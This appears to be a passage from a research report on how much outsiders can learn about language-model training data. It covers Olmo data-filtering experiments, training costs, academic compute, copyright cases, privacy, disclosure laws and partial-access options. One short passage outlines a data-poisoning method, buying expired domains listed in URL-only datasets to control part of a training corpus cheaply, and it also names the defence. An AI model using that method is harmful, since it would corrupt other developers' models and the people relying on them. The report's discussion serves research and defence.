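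The ranking changed most during the second round of fine-tuning and during DPO, and least during reinforcement learning. Olmo's reinforcement learning used only rewards that a program can check, which may explain why it had so little effect. Fine-tuning raised cautious values such as suiting an answer to the user's age, and DPO lowered them again. This agrees with Goodfire's finding but comes from Ai2's own checkpoints, whereas Goodfire reran DPO itself. However, many of the most cautious answers in the test are refusals, so much of the apparent shift in values could be a single change in how readily the model refuses.

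The same researchers tried to predict the changes from the training data. Their predictions were usually better than chance, but they called the results somewhat inconclusive. In one failure, Olmo became less safe after they ran DPO on a public dataset in which the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, apparently because even the chosen answers were less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself. The effect of a pair therefore depends on the model as well as on the difference between the two answers, so it can't be determined from the data alone.

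### When removing the examples changes nothing

Rosser and Lee expected that filtering Olmo 3's fine-tuning data would remove ordinary chatbot habits, but it mostly did not. To save computing time, they trained a small set of weights added to the checkpoint that follows midtraining, using about 25,000 examples, or 1% of the Think model's supervised fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

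For each behaviour, the researchers scored every example with several methods, including a language model judge, probes, activation directions and influence functions. They then removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model. For nearly every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model say it any less. After every bold marker was deleted from the fine-tuning data, the model still used bold as often as before. Training only on coding problems still produced many of the behaviours, though the effects on bold text and validating feelings were weaker and refusal did not increase.

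In a control experiment, removing the training examples that the scoring methods ranked highest reduced harmful answers more than removing examples at random. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on such advice can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the model trained on this mixture did so 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language-model judge scored highest lowered the rate to zero. The rate fell to 2.7% with probes, 6.1% with activation directions and 12.2% with influence functions, compared with 13.9% for random removal.

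The researchers suspect that Olmo had already learned most of these habits in midtraining, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring that character out. Olmo 3's midtraining data does include examples from Tülu 3, which Ai2 also reused for post-training. When the researchers started from a checkpoint before midtraining and repeated the filtering for two behaviours, the filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

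Their scaled-down fine-tuning produced usable answers only 49% of the time by their own measure, compared with 98% for the released Think model and 14.5% for the checkpoint they started from. This limits their results, because some of the change they measured between "before" and "after" may have come from the model rambling less and answering more often.

### Why filtering works in some studies and fails in others

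The studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Refusal was the one behaviour Rosser and Lee could reliably filter, and both Xiao and Aranguri's success and the most useful repair in the Goodfire study involved refusals. Goodfire's failures with fan fiction and flattery also look much like Rosser and Lee's failures.

Results on bold text seem to conflict. Goodfire's team filtered preference data and brought formatting back towards its level before DPO, when the model already used some bold, while deleting every bold marker from fine-tuning data made no difference. But removing data from one stage can undo only what that stage added. If most of a habit comes from midtraining, filtering the fine-tuning data will barely affect it, however accurately researchers pick the examples.

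The type of training probably matters too. A preference pair contrasts a refusal with an answer that complies, so a few thousand mislabelled pairs can push the model consistently in one direction. In supervised fine-tuning, the model only imitates, and thousands of examples that no method would rank highly may each slightly reinforce a habit such as addressing both sides of an argument. The studies also differ in scale, since Xiao and Aranguri repeated OLMo 2's entire DPO stage. Applying Rosser and Lee's seven tests to a full fine-tuning run would show how much of their result comes from the shortcut.

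A ranked list of suspicious examples is weak evidence unless researchers also retrain the model, because some example will score highest for any behaviour, even when no small group of examples caused it.

The disagreement also affects how much of a model's data researchers need. Goodfire's team could predict the effect of DPO on Llama without its pretraining data, because they had the preference pairs and the model from just before DPO. When a repair fails, though, the next step is to search earlier training stages for the same material, as the team did when they found the fan fiction in Olmo's fine-tuning data. Nobody outside Meta can extend that search to Llama's pretraining data.

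## Why do most researchers work on prompting, fine-tuning and applications?

Retraining experiments are a small part of research on language models. Most published work starts with a model that someone else has trained. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) sorted a set of papers, 86.4% of them about language, by the stage of development they investigated. Of the full set, 48.7% investigated inference (running a finished model), 36.1% analysed or adapted a model after pretraining, and only 13.3% focused on pretraining.

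Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern when they surveyed 50 academics for *$100K or 100 Days* about their use of GPUs, the chips that train and run most models. Between 70% and 80% used them for purposes such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models, and 57% for analysing models. Only 17% reported pretraining language or other models with under 1 billion weights.

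These figures are good evidence that most researchers don't work on pretraining, but weaker evidence that most work on prompting, fine-tuning and applications, because the categories are broad. For example, research on inference can include ways to make models run faster, and in the 2025 count, 47.4% of the papers mainly developed algorithms. Counting papers may also exaggerate how many people work on prompting, since one person can finish several prompting studies in the time a pretraining study takes.

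Research on applications of language models grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) sorted 16,979 papers into 40 topics. Applications rose from 0.9% of the papers before 2023 to 7% in 2023, the fastest growth of any topic. Academics working without industry partners were three times as likely as company researchers to write about applications and benchmarks. Company researchers wrote two to three times as often about methods, especially efficiency and model design. Twenty-three of the 50 most cited papers of 2023 presented a newly trained model, and 19 of those had an author from industry.

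### Which models do researchers use?

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles published up to June 2026 for the language models researchers used. Of the 2026 papers that used only one family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight family. The recent growth in open-weight use came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. After statistical adjustment, 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open-weight models, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China.

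Researchers seem to adopt open-weight models when good ones are available, partly because these models suit scientific work better and partly because researchers can fine-tune them. *Position* (2025), a paper on open and closed models in healthcare, examined 6,198 papers that mentioned influential language models and found that interest in open models surged after 2023, mainly because people were fine-tuning them. Downloading the weights saved them the cost of training a model from scratch.

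But the shift doesn't give researchers much more access to training data, since Qwen's pretraining corpus is as private as ChatGPT's.

### What does a training run cost?

A rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens:

$$C \approx 6ND.$$

To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by an activation and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working backwards through the network to find the gradients then takes about four more operations per weight, because the computer must calculate how the loss depends on both the activations and the weights. This count leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing tokens with one another in the attention layers.

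A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens as Pythia was, needs

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^{11}) = 1.26 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}.$$

For 32 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the larger Olmo 3 model, the figure is $1.15 \times 10^{24}$, or 91 times as many.

How long this takes depends on the speed a chip reaches in practice. In an interview with Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast, Dirk Groeneveld of Ai2 put the long-run speed for a 7-billion-weight OLMo model at about 7,000 tokens per second on each of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the rule above, that is $2.94 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The smaller run would therefore take

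$$\frac{1.26 \times 10^{22}}{2.94 \times 10^{14}} \approx 4.3 \times 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 11{,}900 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

The table uses the same speed for both models. The rental price of $2.50 per hour is a round figure for illustration, since prices vary by provider and contract. The cost of owning the chips is based on the $250,000 that Khandelwal and colleagues gave in 2024 as the price of a machine with eight H100s. Spread over five years of constant use, that is $0.71 per GPU-hour, excluding electricity and staff.

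| | 7 billion weights, 300 billion tokens | 32 billion weights, 6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU-hours | 11,900 | 1.09 million |
| Time on one machine with eight H100s | 62 days | 15.5 years |
| Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour | $30,000 | $2.7 million |
| Cost at $0.71 per GPU-hour | $8,500 | $780,000 |

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that eight H100s could train the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model in 32 days, or about 6,100 GPU-hours. They extrapolated from a few training steps timed on one machine, and they warn that real runs may take longer.

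The final run is also only part of the cost, because developers need to test their data and settings on smaller models, and some large runs fail. A university group could perhaps afford to train the smaller model in the table once, but it would need a big grant or a sponsor to train the larger one, even if nothing went wrong.

### How much computing do academics have?

The typical respondent to the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had access to H100s, then the newest GPUs, and 85% had no budget for renting computers in the cloud. 41% said their cluster didn't support training across machines, so even researchers whose university owned several machines could not always combine them.

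Access to computing power varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s, which are older consumer graphics cards. A Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s.

Khandelwal and colleagues' survey was small, and they recruited people through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels in April 2024, so it gives only a rough picture. Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their computing cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower. Lee and colleagues found similar dissatisfaction in 2023, in the only earlier survey of this kind that Khandelwal and colleagues knew of. That survey covered people in industry as well as academia, but only in language research.

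Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how many days it would take to repeat the training of Pythia models on different hardware.

| Pythia model (number of weights) | Four RTX 3090s | Four A100s | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 410 million | 35 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 18 days | 4 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 71 days | 15 days |
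| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 170 days | 32 days |

A typical academic could therefore train the smallest of these models, and one with four A100s and enough time could train the 1-billion-weight model. Cost explains why so few academics pretrain models of 7 billion weights or more, but it doesn't fully explain why only 17% pretrain models that their own hardware could handle. Part of the reason may be that people overestimate the cost. The team started from the observation that academics commonly assume they can't pretrain models, and argued that the lack of clear information about costs is a barrier.

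### Skill, data and deadlines

Training a model also takes engineering experience that few academics have. In the interview with Interconnects, the OLMo team described a 70-billion-weight model whose training stalled in early 2024 after about 1.3 trillion tokens. By the formula above, the run had used 43 times as many operations by then as the 7-billion-weight example. The larger model's loss kept spiking and its gradients kept growing. Whenever the size of the gradients reached 0.4, training broke down, whatever settings the team changed.

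They solved the problem by finding milder versions of the same symptoms in a 7-billion-weight model, where they could test a change in about 12 hours. They also compared their setup with that of Amber, a fully open model from the LLM360 project that had trained without these problems. One cause was how they had chosen the random starting weights. Their choice had looked better than the alternative over the first 100 to 200 billion tokens, and its weakness only appeared much later in training. Someone with a few GPUs and a few weeks could not have discovered this.

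A shortage of data and recipes was a serious obstacle when the OLMo project began in February 2023. Luca Soldaini, one of its data leads, recalled that the team would have preferred not to build a corpus. The developers of the Falcon models had released part of their corpus, but it was smaller than the 2 trillion tokens Ai2 wanted, so the team spent March to the end of June building its own. Outsiders can now reuse Ai2's data and code. Groeneveld estimated that an experienced person could get a training program working on a new cluster in about a week. Data is still an obstacle for anyone who wants to repeat the training of Llama or Qwen, or to build an open model that competes with the best commercial ones.

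*Public Intelligence*, an opinion piece from July 2026, calls data the hardest part of building open models, ahead of people and computing power, mainly because of copyright. Copyright matters more for a competitive model than for a small experiment on text that is already public. The piece also argues that the prospect of getting rich has drawn many young researchers away from more ethical work. That seems plausible, given the demand for people who can train large models, but it gives no figures on how many have left.

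Short publication and degree cycles probably discourage pretraining too. This is conjecture, but the training times make it plausible. To compare two corpora with three random seeds each, a student with four A100s would have to train six models. At 1 billion weights each, that takes 108 days in total, even with no mistakes and no wait for GPUs. In that time, the student could run many prompting experiments and revise the question after each one.

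The idea that funders prefer applications is also conjecture. An agency may find a medical chatbot easier to justify than a study of how induction heads form, but this doesn't show that funding decisions moved researchers toward applications. Movva and colleagues likewise note that their data show how research topics changed but not why.

### Reviewers, products and company partners

Some evidence suggests that reviewers expect results on commercial models. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on language technology, tells reviewers not to ask for comparisons with closed models. Michaelov and colleagues say they know of no other policy on studying closed models. The rule suggests that some reviewers had been asking for these comparisons, but it doesn't show how often, or whether their requests kept anyone from studying training.

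Convenience is a better-documented reason. Michaelov and colleagues cite several surveys that found closed models common in research and, in many cases, becoming more so. They point out that companies design these products to be easy to use and often offer free or cheap versions. Running an open-weight model locally takes more expertise and equipment. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who analyse interviews and other texts, estimates that a Qwen model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes of memory just to load. That is modest for a computer scientist, but a sociologist with 40 interviews to analyse may reasonably prefer a chat interface. Hosted versions of open-weight models are now closer to closed models in convenience because they run on someone else's hardware.

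Many people who publish on language models also come from other fields. In 2023, 49.5% of first authors on language-model papers had never co-written a paper on language technology. These newcomers wrote more often about applications and the natural sciences, while experienced authors wrote more about interpretability and evaluation. A lawyer who tests whether a model can summarise contracts may have no interest in training one, however cheap it becomes. Newcomers like these probably account for part of the growth in applications, and their choice can be explained without any obstacle to pretraining.

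Academics can sometimes get computing power by working with a company, but the company's interests seem to shape the research. Movva and colleagues found that joint papers covered much the same topics as papers by companies alone, including efficiency and translation. Neither group of papers included much work on bias or interpretability. They suggest that many of the joint papers came from student internships, where a company's priorities may carry more weight. Partnerships may therefore help academics study training methods that companies care about, but they are less promising for research on how a model's mechanisms form.

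### Why the choice can be reasonable

Prompting and fine-tuning take far less computation than pretraining. Running 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each through a 7-billion-weight model takes about 2 operations per weight per token, or $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ in total, about 1/90,000 of the computation for the training run in the earlier example. Fine-tuning all the weights on the same 10 million tokens takes three times as much computation as running the prompts, or about 24 minutes of H100 time at the OLMo team's speed. A researcher can repeat the experiment with ten seeds in an afternoon, and someone who doubts the result can check it the next day.

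Deployed products are also the systems that affect people, so Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for research on those effects. Documenting that a popular chatbot gives biased advice is useful even when nobody can tell which part of the system caused the bias. Researchers likewise studied gender bias in Google Translate without knowing how Google had trained it. A small open model would not suit this work because few people use one for advice.

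Experiments on closed models can be easy to run, but their findings may not last, because providers change and retire the models. Michaelov and colleagues therefore question what researchers learn from such experiments if the conclusions aren't reliable.

This objection is strong when researchers make general claims about language models, such as that a certain style of prompt improves reasoning. It is weaker when they claim only that a particular product did something harmful in a particular month. Researchers who fine-tune downloaded weights can avoid the problem of retired models by keeping a copy, but people may still lose interest in the finding once they move on to newer models. The same can happen to research on training, but it has the advantage that others can repeat the experiment on a newer model to see whether the explanation still holds.

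Choices that make sense for individual researchers can still leave the field with too few controlled experiments. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 model trained on images and their captions. Many people credited its success to its loss function, which rewarded it for matching images to the right captions. Controlled experiments later showed that the loss function deserved less credit, but Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that these came three years after the model. Access also affects which questions researchers ask. Movva and colleagues found that a topic containing many studies of models' internal representations was shrinking in 2023, and suggested that the private activations of models such as GPT-4 might be one reason.

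### Pretraining for a few thousand dollars

Pretraining a given model takes much less time than it used to. Ai2's first complete run of a 7-billion-weight OLMo took 35 days, and the team could later train the same model in three. Some of this speedup requires no new hardware. EleutherAI trained the 1-billion-weight Pythia on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s would take 41 days with standard software settings. By testing combinations of settings that speed up calculations or save memory, they cut the estimate to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. They kept the batch size and number of training steps the same, so the resulting model should still be comparable to the original.

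Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Tsinghua University, reduced the cost further in *Puro-2B* by designing a new model around cheap hardware. They trained models with about 2 billion weights on consumer graphics cards (RTX 5090s). Their best model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 17.6 days and cost about $6,900. A version trained on about 920 billion tokens cost about $4,400 and had a higher average score than Qwen2-1.5B across 15 tests. Using the same accounting, they estimate that repeating SmolLM3's training would cost $719,000 for a model with 3 billion weights.

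By the $6ND$ rule, training the best Puro model took $1.68 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a third more than the 7-billion-weight example. Training was cheap largely because the team priced an hour on an RTX 5090 at about $0.31. They also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which is faster than with 16-bit numbers, and kept the main copy of the weights at higher precision.

The order of the data also helped. In the second phase of training, the team sorted the text from each source that had quality scores so that higher-scoring documents came later. They then averaged the weights of six checkpoints from near the end. They fitted a curve to runs with smaller training budgets and estimated that a model trained on randomly ordered data would have needed 2.4 times the budget to reach the same score.

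The reported cost covers only the two training phases of one successful run, not the smaller experiments the team used to choose the data and settings. An investment firm provided GPUs, and the second phase used 96 of them at once. A lab with eight RTX 5090s would need about 74 days for the $4,400 version, even if the cards worked together without loss of speed. Renting GPUs would be faster, but most academics in the 2024 survey had no money for it.

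A controlled experiment also needs several runs. Luo and colleagues reduced the cost of theirs by starting every version from the same checkpoint at the end of the first phase. At their prices, two versions of the second phase with three seeds each would cost about $17,000, including $1,840 for the shared first phase. This design suits questions about the order or mixture of data late in training. Leaving a subject out of the training data altogether would mean paying for the first phase again.

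The team used the models to test whether the order of pretraining data still matters after post-training. They applied the same supervised fine-tuning to the model pretrained on ordered data and the one pretrained on randomly ordered data. The model pretrained on ordered data scored higher on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in repeated runs. Nobody could run this comparison with a finished open-weight model, because it was pretrained on data in only one order, which outsiders don't know.

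Researchers could use models like Puro-2B in the same way to study contamination, filtering or how circuits form. The team released the data, the code and ten checkpoints. Ten checkpoints are too few to follow a circuit step by step through early training, so researchers who want to do that would need to rerun the first phase of training and save more.

The models are less suitable for studying abilities that appear only at larger sizes. A failure in Puro-2B might mean only that the model is too small, as with the rare tasks in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The models were also trained on sequences of only 4,096 tokens. Researchers who want to study how a model learns to work through a long document, or to keep track of a task over several hours, would need a different model and probably a much larger budget.

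## Why do most developers withhold training data, and what partial access is possible?

Cheaper training helps only researchers who have text to train on, and the companies behind the most widely used models don't release their training data. Most don't describe it in much detail either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve of these cover how a company acquired its data, three how it processed the data, and five the data's properties, such as its size, its mix of languages and whether outsiders can get access to it. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies tended to score poorly on acquisition and properties, and that none adequately disclosed how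 far its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models.

Scores fell partly because the team made several indicators stricter and added companies that scored badly. But Meta's score dropped by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26 overall, even though both release their models' weights.

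IBM scored 95, so American law evidently doesn't stop a company from describing its data. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency. Describing a corpus is much less risky than publishing it, and the usual reasons for secrecy don't apply equally to both. OpenAI cited two of these reasons, competition and safety, when it left out how it had built the dataset from its GPT-4 report in March 2023. Outsiders usually add copyright and privacy.

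### Copyright

American courts have not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted text without permission. The answer depends on fair use, a rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully acquired books and scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated books and keeping them in a central library was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports about 482,000 eligible works, or roughly $3,100 each before fees. The settlement doesn't cover the text that Anthropic's models produce or anything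 the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* the same month, but his reason was that the authors had presented too little evidence that training harmed the market for their books. He stressed that other cases could have a different outcome.

In the first federal appeal ruling on fair use in AI training, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit decided against the developer. It held that ROSS, a legal start-up, had not made fair use of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) when it trained a search tool on memos based on them. According to National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best", because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. The court distinguished the tool, which couldn't write new text, from generative AI, so the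 ruling doesn't settle whether training chatbots on copyrighted text is fair use.

The largest pending case combines suits by The New York Times, other publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Both sides have asked for a ruling on fair use without a trial, and on 6 November 2026 the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside parties, as Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports. The US Justice Department supports the developers, according to Eslinger (2026), in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, a figure from Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The usual statutory minimum is $750 for each infringed work. If OpenAI lost on every one and each qualified separately, it would owe at least

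$$10.8 \times 10^6 \times \$750 = \$8.1 \text{ billion}.$$

Even an honest description of a corpus can create legal risk. Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source. Writers who sued Meta in July 2023 cited that passage in their complaint. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that said only that the data came from publicly available sources. That gap is too short for the lawsuit alone to explain the change, but later developers could see that the earlier disclosure had led to a lawsuit.

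### Why publishing a corpus is riskier than training on it

Copyright law treats copying a work and distributing it as separate acts. A developer can argue that training transforms a book into something new, a set of weights, but it can't easily say the same about posting the whole book online for download.

In *Kadrey*, the court ruled that Meta's training was fair use but left open the claim that Meta had shared books with strangers while downloading them. BitTorrent, the file-sharing system Meta used, normally uploads pieces of a file to other users during a download. Meta argues that any uploading was part of the same fair use. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that the writers suing Meta now have a court order for records of every command typed on the servers involved. The case concerns pirated books, so it isn't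 a direct precedent for a research corpus, but anyone who publishes a corpus is deliberately distributing it.

Books3 was part of the Pile, the corpus used to train Pythia, and made up about 12% of the training mix. Anyone could download it. In early 2021, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded all 196,640 books, according to the ruling quoted in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI training is a win* (Lee, 2025). In the summer of 2023, the website hosting Books3 removed it after a complaint from Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Shortly afterwards, The Atlantic published a search tool that let authors check whether their books were in the collection.

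The takedown removed the copy that researchers used, but companies that had already downloaded the books still had theirs. Researchers who now get the Pile without Books3 can't check whether Pythia memorised a passage from a novel. If they retrain the model to test the effect of a change, the new model would also differ from the original because the books are missing.

Neither outcome of the OpenAI case is likely to make the large corpora public. If OpenAI wins, developers will have a stronger right to train on text but no new right to republish it. If it loses, they will probably buy more licences, and a publisher that sells text for training has good reason to forbid the buyer from giving it away. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that the Third Circuit has already counted lost licensing income from training data as a harm, which the two California judges refused to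 do.

Non-commercial researchers are in a somewhat better legal position. The US Copyright Office considers research uses that don't reproduce works in their outputs likely to be fair, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). But this is an agency's opinion, and it concerns training on works, not republishing them. Universities also can't absorb the financial consequences of a legal mistake the way a large company can. argmin's *Open and Shut*, an opinion piece, complains that the FBI pursues people who run pirate libraries while AI companies pay billion-dollar settlements and carry on. Legal uncertainty therefore probably deters the developers most willing to publish their data more than it deters those who never intended to.

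### Personal data

A web crawl contains names, phone numbers and posts about people's illnesses. Much of this is already public, but a corpus gathers it in one place and preserves it after the original pages are gone. If someone asks a company to delete their details, the company can remove them from its own corpus before training the next model, but it can't remove them from copies that other people downloaded if the corpus was released.

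Some companies also train on users' conversations, which were never public. In the OpenAI litigation, the court ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs, but nobody proposed publishing them. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing them over, and a protective order limits who may see them (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*).

Privacy is a good reason not to publish some data, but a poor reason to refuse to name sources, dates and quantities. Developers can also filter a corpus before releasing it, although filters miss things. Secrecy can also harm the people in the data, because outsiders can't find abusive material in a private dataset. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found links to images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public image dataset. Its owners withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

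### Competition and misuse

Competition probably explains much of the secrecy. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing shortage of information about commercial models to companies protecting their competitive advantage. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that training data is a form of technology, and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. xAI argued similarly when it sued California in December 2025, claiming that a law on disclosing training data would force it to reveal trade secrets.

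The claim that data recipes are valuable is credible. Olmo 3's mathematics scores rose sharply during its short midtraining stage, and a rival who knew how to choose the data for such a stage could avoid many experiments. But this mainly justifies withholding the mixing proportions, the filters and any text the company paid experts to write, and is a weaker reason to hide whether a public exam was in the corpus. Recipes also become less valuable over time, so a company could release a model's data when it retires the model. Copyright and privacy would still be obstacles to publishing the text itself.

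The risk of misuse is a narrower reason for secrecy. Someone who wants dangerous biological information can already search the web, so publishing a general crawl would help them little. A list of the documents that a safety filter removed would be more useful to them, because it would save them the search. The developer could withhold that list and publish the rest.

There is better evidence that publishing a list of web addresses can help someone tamper with training. Some datasets contain only addresses, and each user downloads the content afresh. In 2023, a group that included Nicholas Carlini of Google showed that an attacker could buy expired domains on such lists and put new content there. They estimated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for $60. Fuller disclosure is safer than partial disclosure in this case, because publishing the content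 itself prevents the attack, as does publishing a digital fingerprint of each file so that users can detect changes.

### What the disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty took effect in August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. In the official template, providers name the large public datasets they used, give the type of private and licensed data, and list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content supplied (smaller companies list fewer). They also describe their use of user data and machine-generated data, and how they respected opt-outs. Under the Act, the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, to protect trade secrets.

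Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train generative AI systems released since 2022. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the collection dates, any cleaning, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or machine-generated text.

These summaries may tell a publisher whether a company scraped its site. They offer much less to someone studying how a model behaves.

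| Study | What the researchers needed | What a summary provides |
|---|---|---|
| Drug names in Olmo 3 | A count of each name in the corpus | No word counts |
| Paraphrased test questions | The text of each dataset | The names of some datasets |
| Dates of a model's Wikipedia knowledge | Every old copy of the same articles | The dates of collection |
| OLMo 2's harmful habit | Each preference pair and the model that wrote each answer | Whether there was machine-generated data and, in Europe, which available models produced it |
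| Filtering out hazardous biology | The corpus, the filter and the training code | A general description of the filtering |

The quantities are vague as well. The European template has one box for text corpora of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Pythia's 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion would both go in it.

Knowing the name of a data source only partly narrows down what a model was trained on. If a training data summary names Common Crawl and a researcher finds a test question there, the match shows only that the model could have seen the question. Developers discard most of what they take from Common Crawl, and each developer's filters keep a different set of text.

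### Which questions can partial access answer?

Between a summary and a complete release there are several other arrangements. The table gives a judgment of what each supports.

| Route | Which model can researchers study? | Exact matches and word counts | Influence of documents | Internal computations | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly licensed corpus | One trained on it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
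| Corpus rebuilt from a recipe | An imitation of the original | Only for the imitation | Only for the imitation | Yes | Yes, for the imitation |
| Search without download | The original | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared service for model internals | The original, if open-weight | No | No | Yes | No |
| Supervised access to private data | The original | Yes | If the developer supplies gradients | If the developer allows it | Rarely |

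#### Text that developers can republish

The Common Pile, which EleutherAI and its partners released in June 2025, contains only text that is in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. It holds 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including government documents, research papers and old books. The team trained two 7-billion-weight models on it, both called Comma v0.1, using 1 and 2 trillion tokens. They performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size trained with a similar amount of computation. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result shows that openly licensed and public-domain text can produce a usable research model, but not that it can produce one as good as the strongest models.

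This corpus may be the best foundation for controlled experiments, because nobody is likely to force its removal as happened with Books3. The remaining risk is that someone has uploaded another person's work under a licence they had no right to grant. The corpus also contains less everyday conversation and recent fiction than the open web, so it is less suitable for studying abilities that depend on such text.

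Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, uses a broader range of text and lets website owners opt out. Many sites have a file called robots.txt listing what automated crawlers may collect. Developers normally follow the file as it stood at the time of the crawl. The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively, so if a site opts out this year, the team also drops the pages that older crawls collected from it. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule for version 1.5, which adds images and audio.

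How strict a robots.txt opt-out filter is depends on how the team treats sites it has no record for. For MINT-1T, a collection of web pages and their images, keeping only images from domains in the team's robots.txt database would have discarded about 96% of the collection. The team instead removed only domains known to have opted out, or about 2%. Most of the collection therefore stayed in because the team had no information about the sites it came from. The team noted that it could not apply opt-outs at all to datasets that didn't record the page an image came from. Robots.txt also doesn't protect an author whose book someone else has posted, since only the site's owner controls the file.

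The Apertus team also removes personal information from the text and trains with a "Goldfish loss", which skips some randomly chosen tokens. If it skipped one token in 50, the model would never be trained to predict 10 of the tokens in a 500-token passage. If the model could predict each of those from context 70% of the time, its chance of reproducing the whole passage would be $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. This reduces the legal risk from outputs, but it also makes Apertus an unusual model for research on memorisation.

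Xu and colleagues list the exact version and licence of every dataset, and all the datasets can be downloaded. Honouring later opt-outs will still conflict with repeating the training exactly. Someone who rebuilds the corpus in 2028 and respects that year's opt-outs will have a smaller one than Apertus was trained on.

#### Corpora rebuilt from a recipe

When a developer describes its training data but doesn't release it, others can try to assemble something similar. RedPajama, from 2023, followed Meta's description of the first Llama corpus and reached about 1.2 trillion tokens. Its copy of Wikipedia dated from March 2023, the month after Meta released Llama, so it must contain text that wasn't in Llama's training data. Its books section was later removed because of the complaints about Books3.

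Researchers can train a new model on such a corpus and study that model thoroughly. They can also use the corpus to test general claims, such as whether a filter improves results, but not to show that Llama saw a particular exam question. The method depends on how much the developer discloses, and papers on recent commercial models rarely give enough detail to follow.

#### Searching without downloading

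A developer could keep its corpus private and let outsiders search it with a tool like infini-gram. This would settle many arguments about contamination, such as whether Qwen improved when trained with random rewards because its corpus already contained MATH-500 questions.

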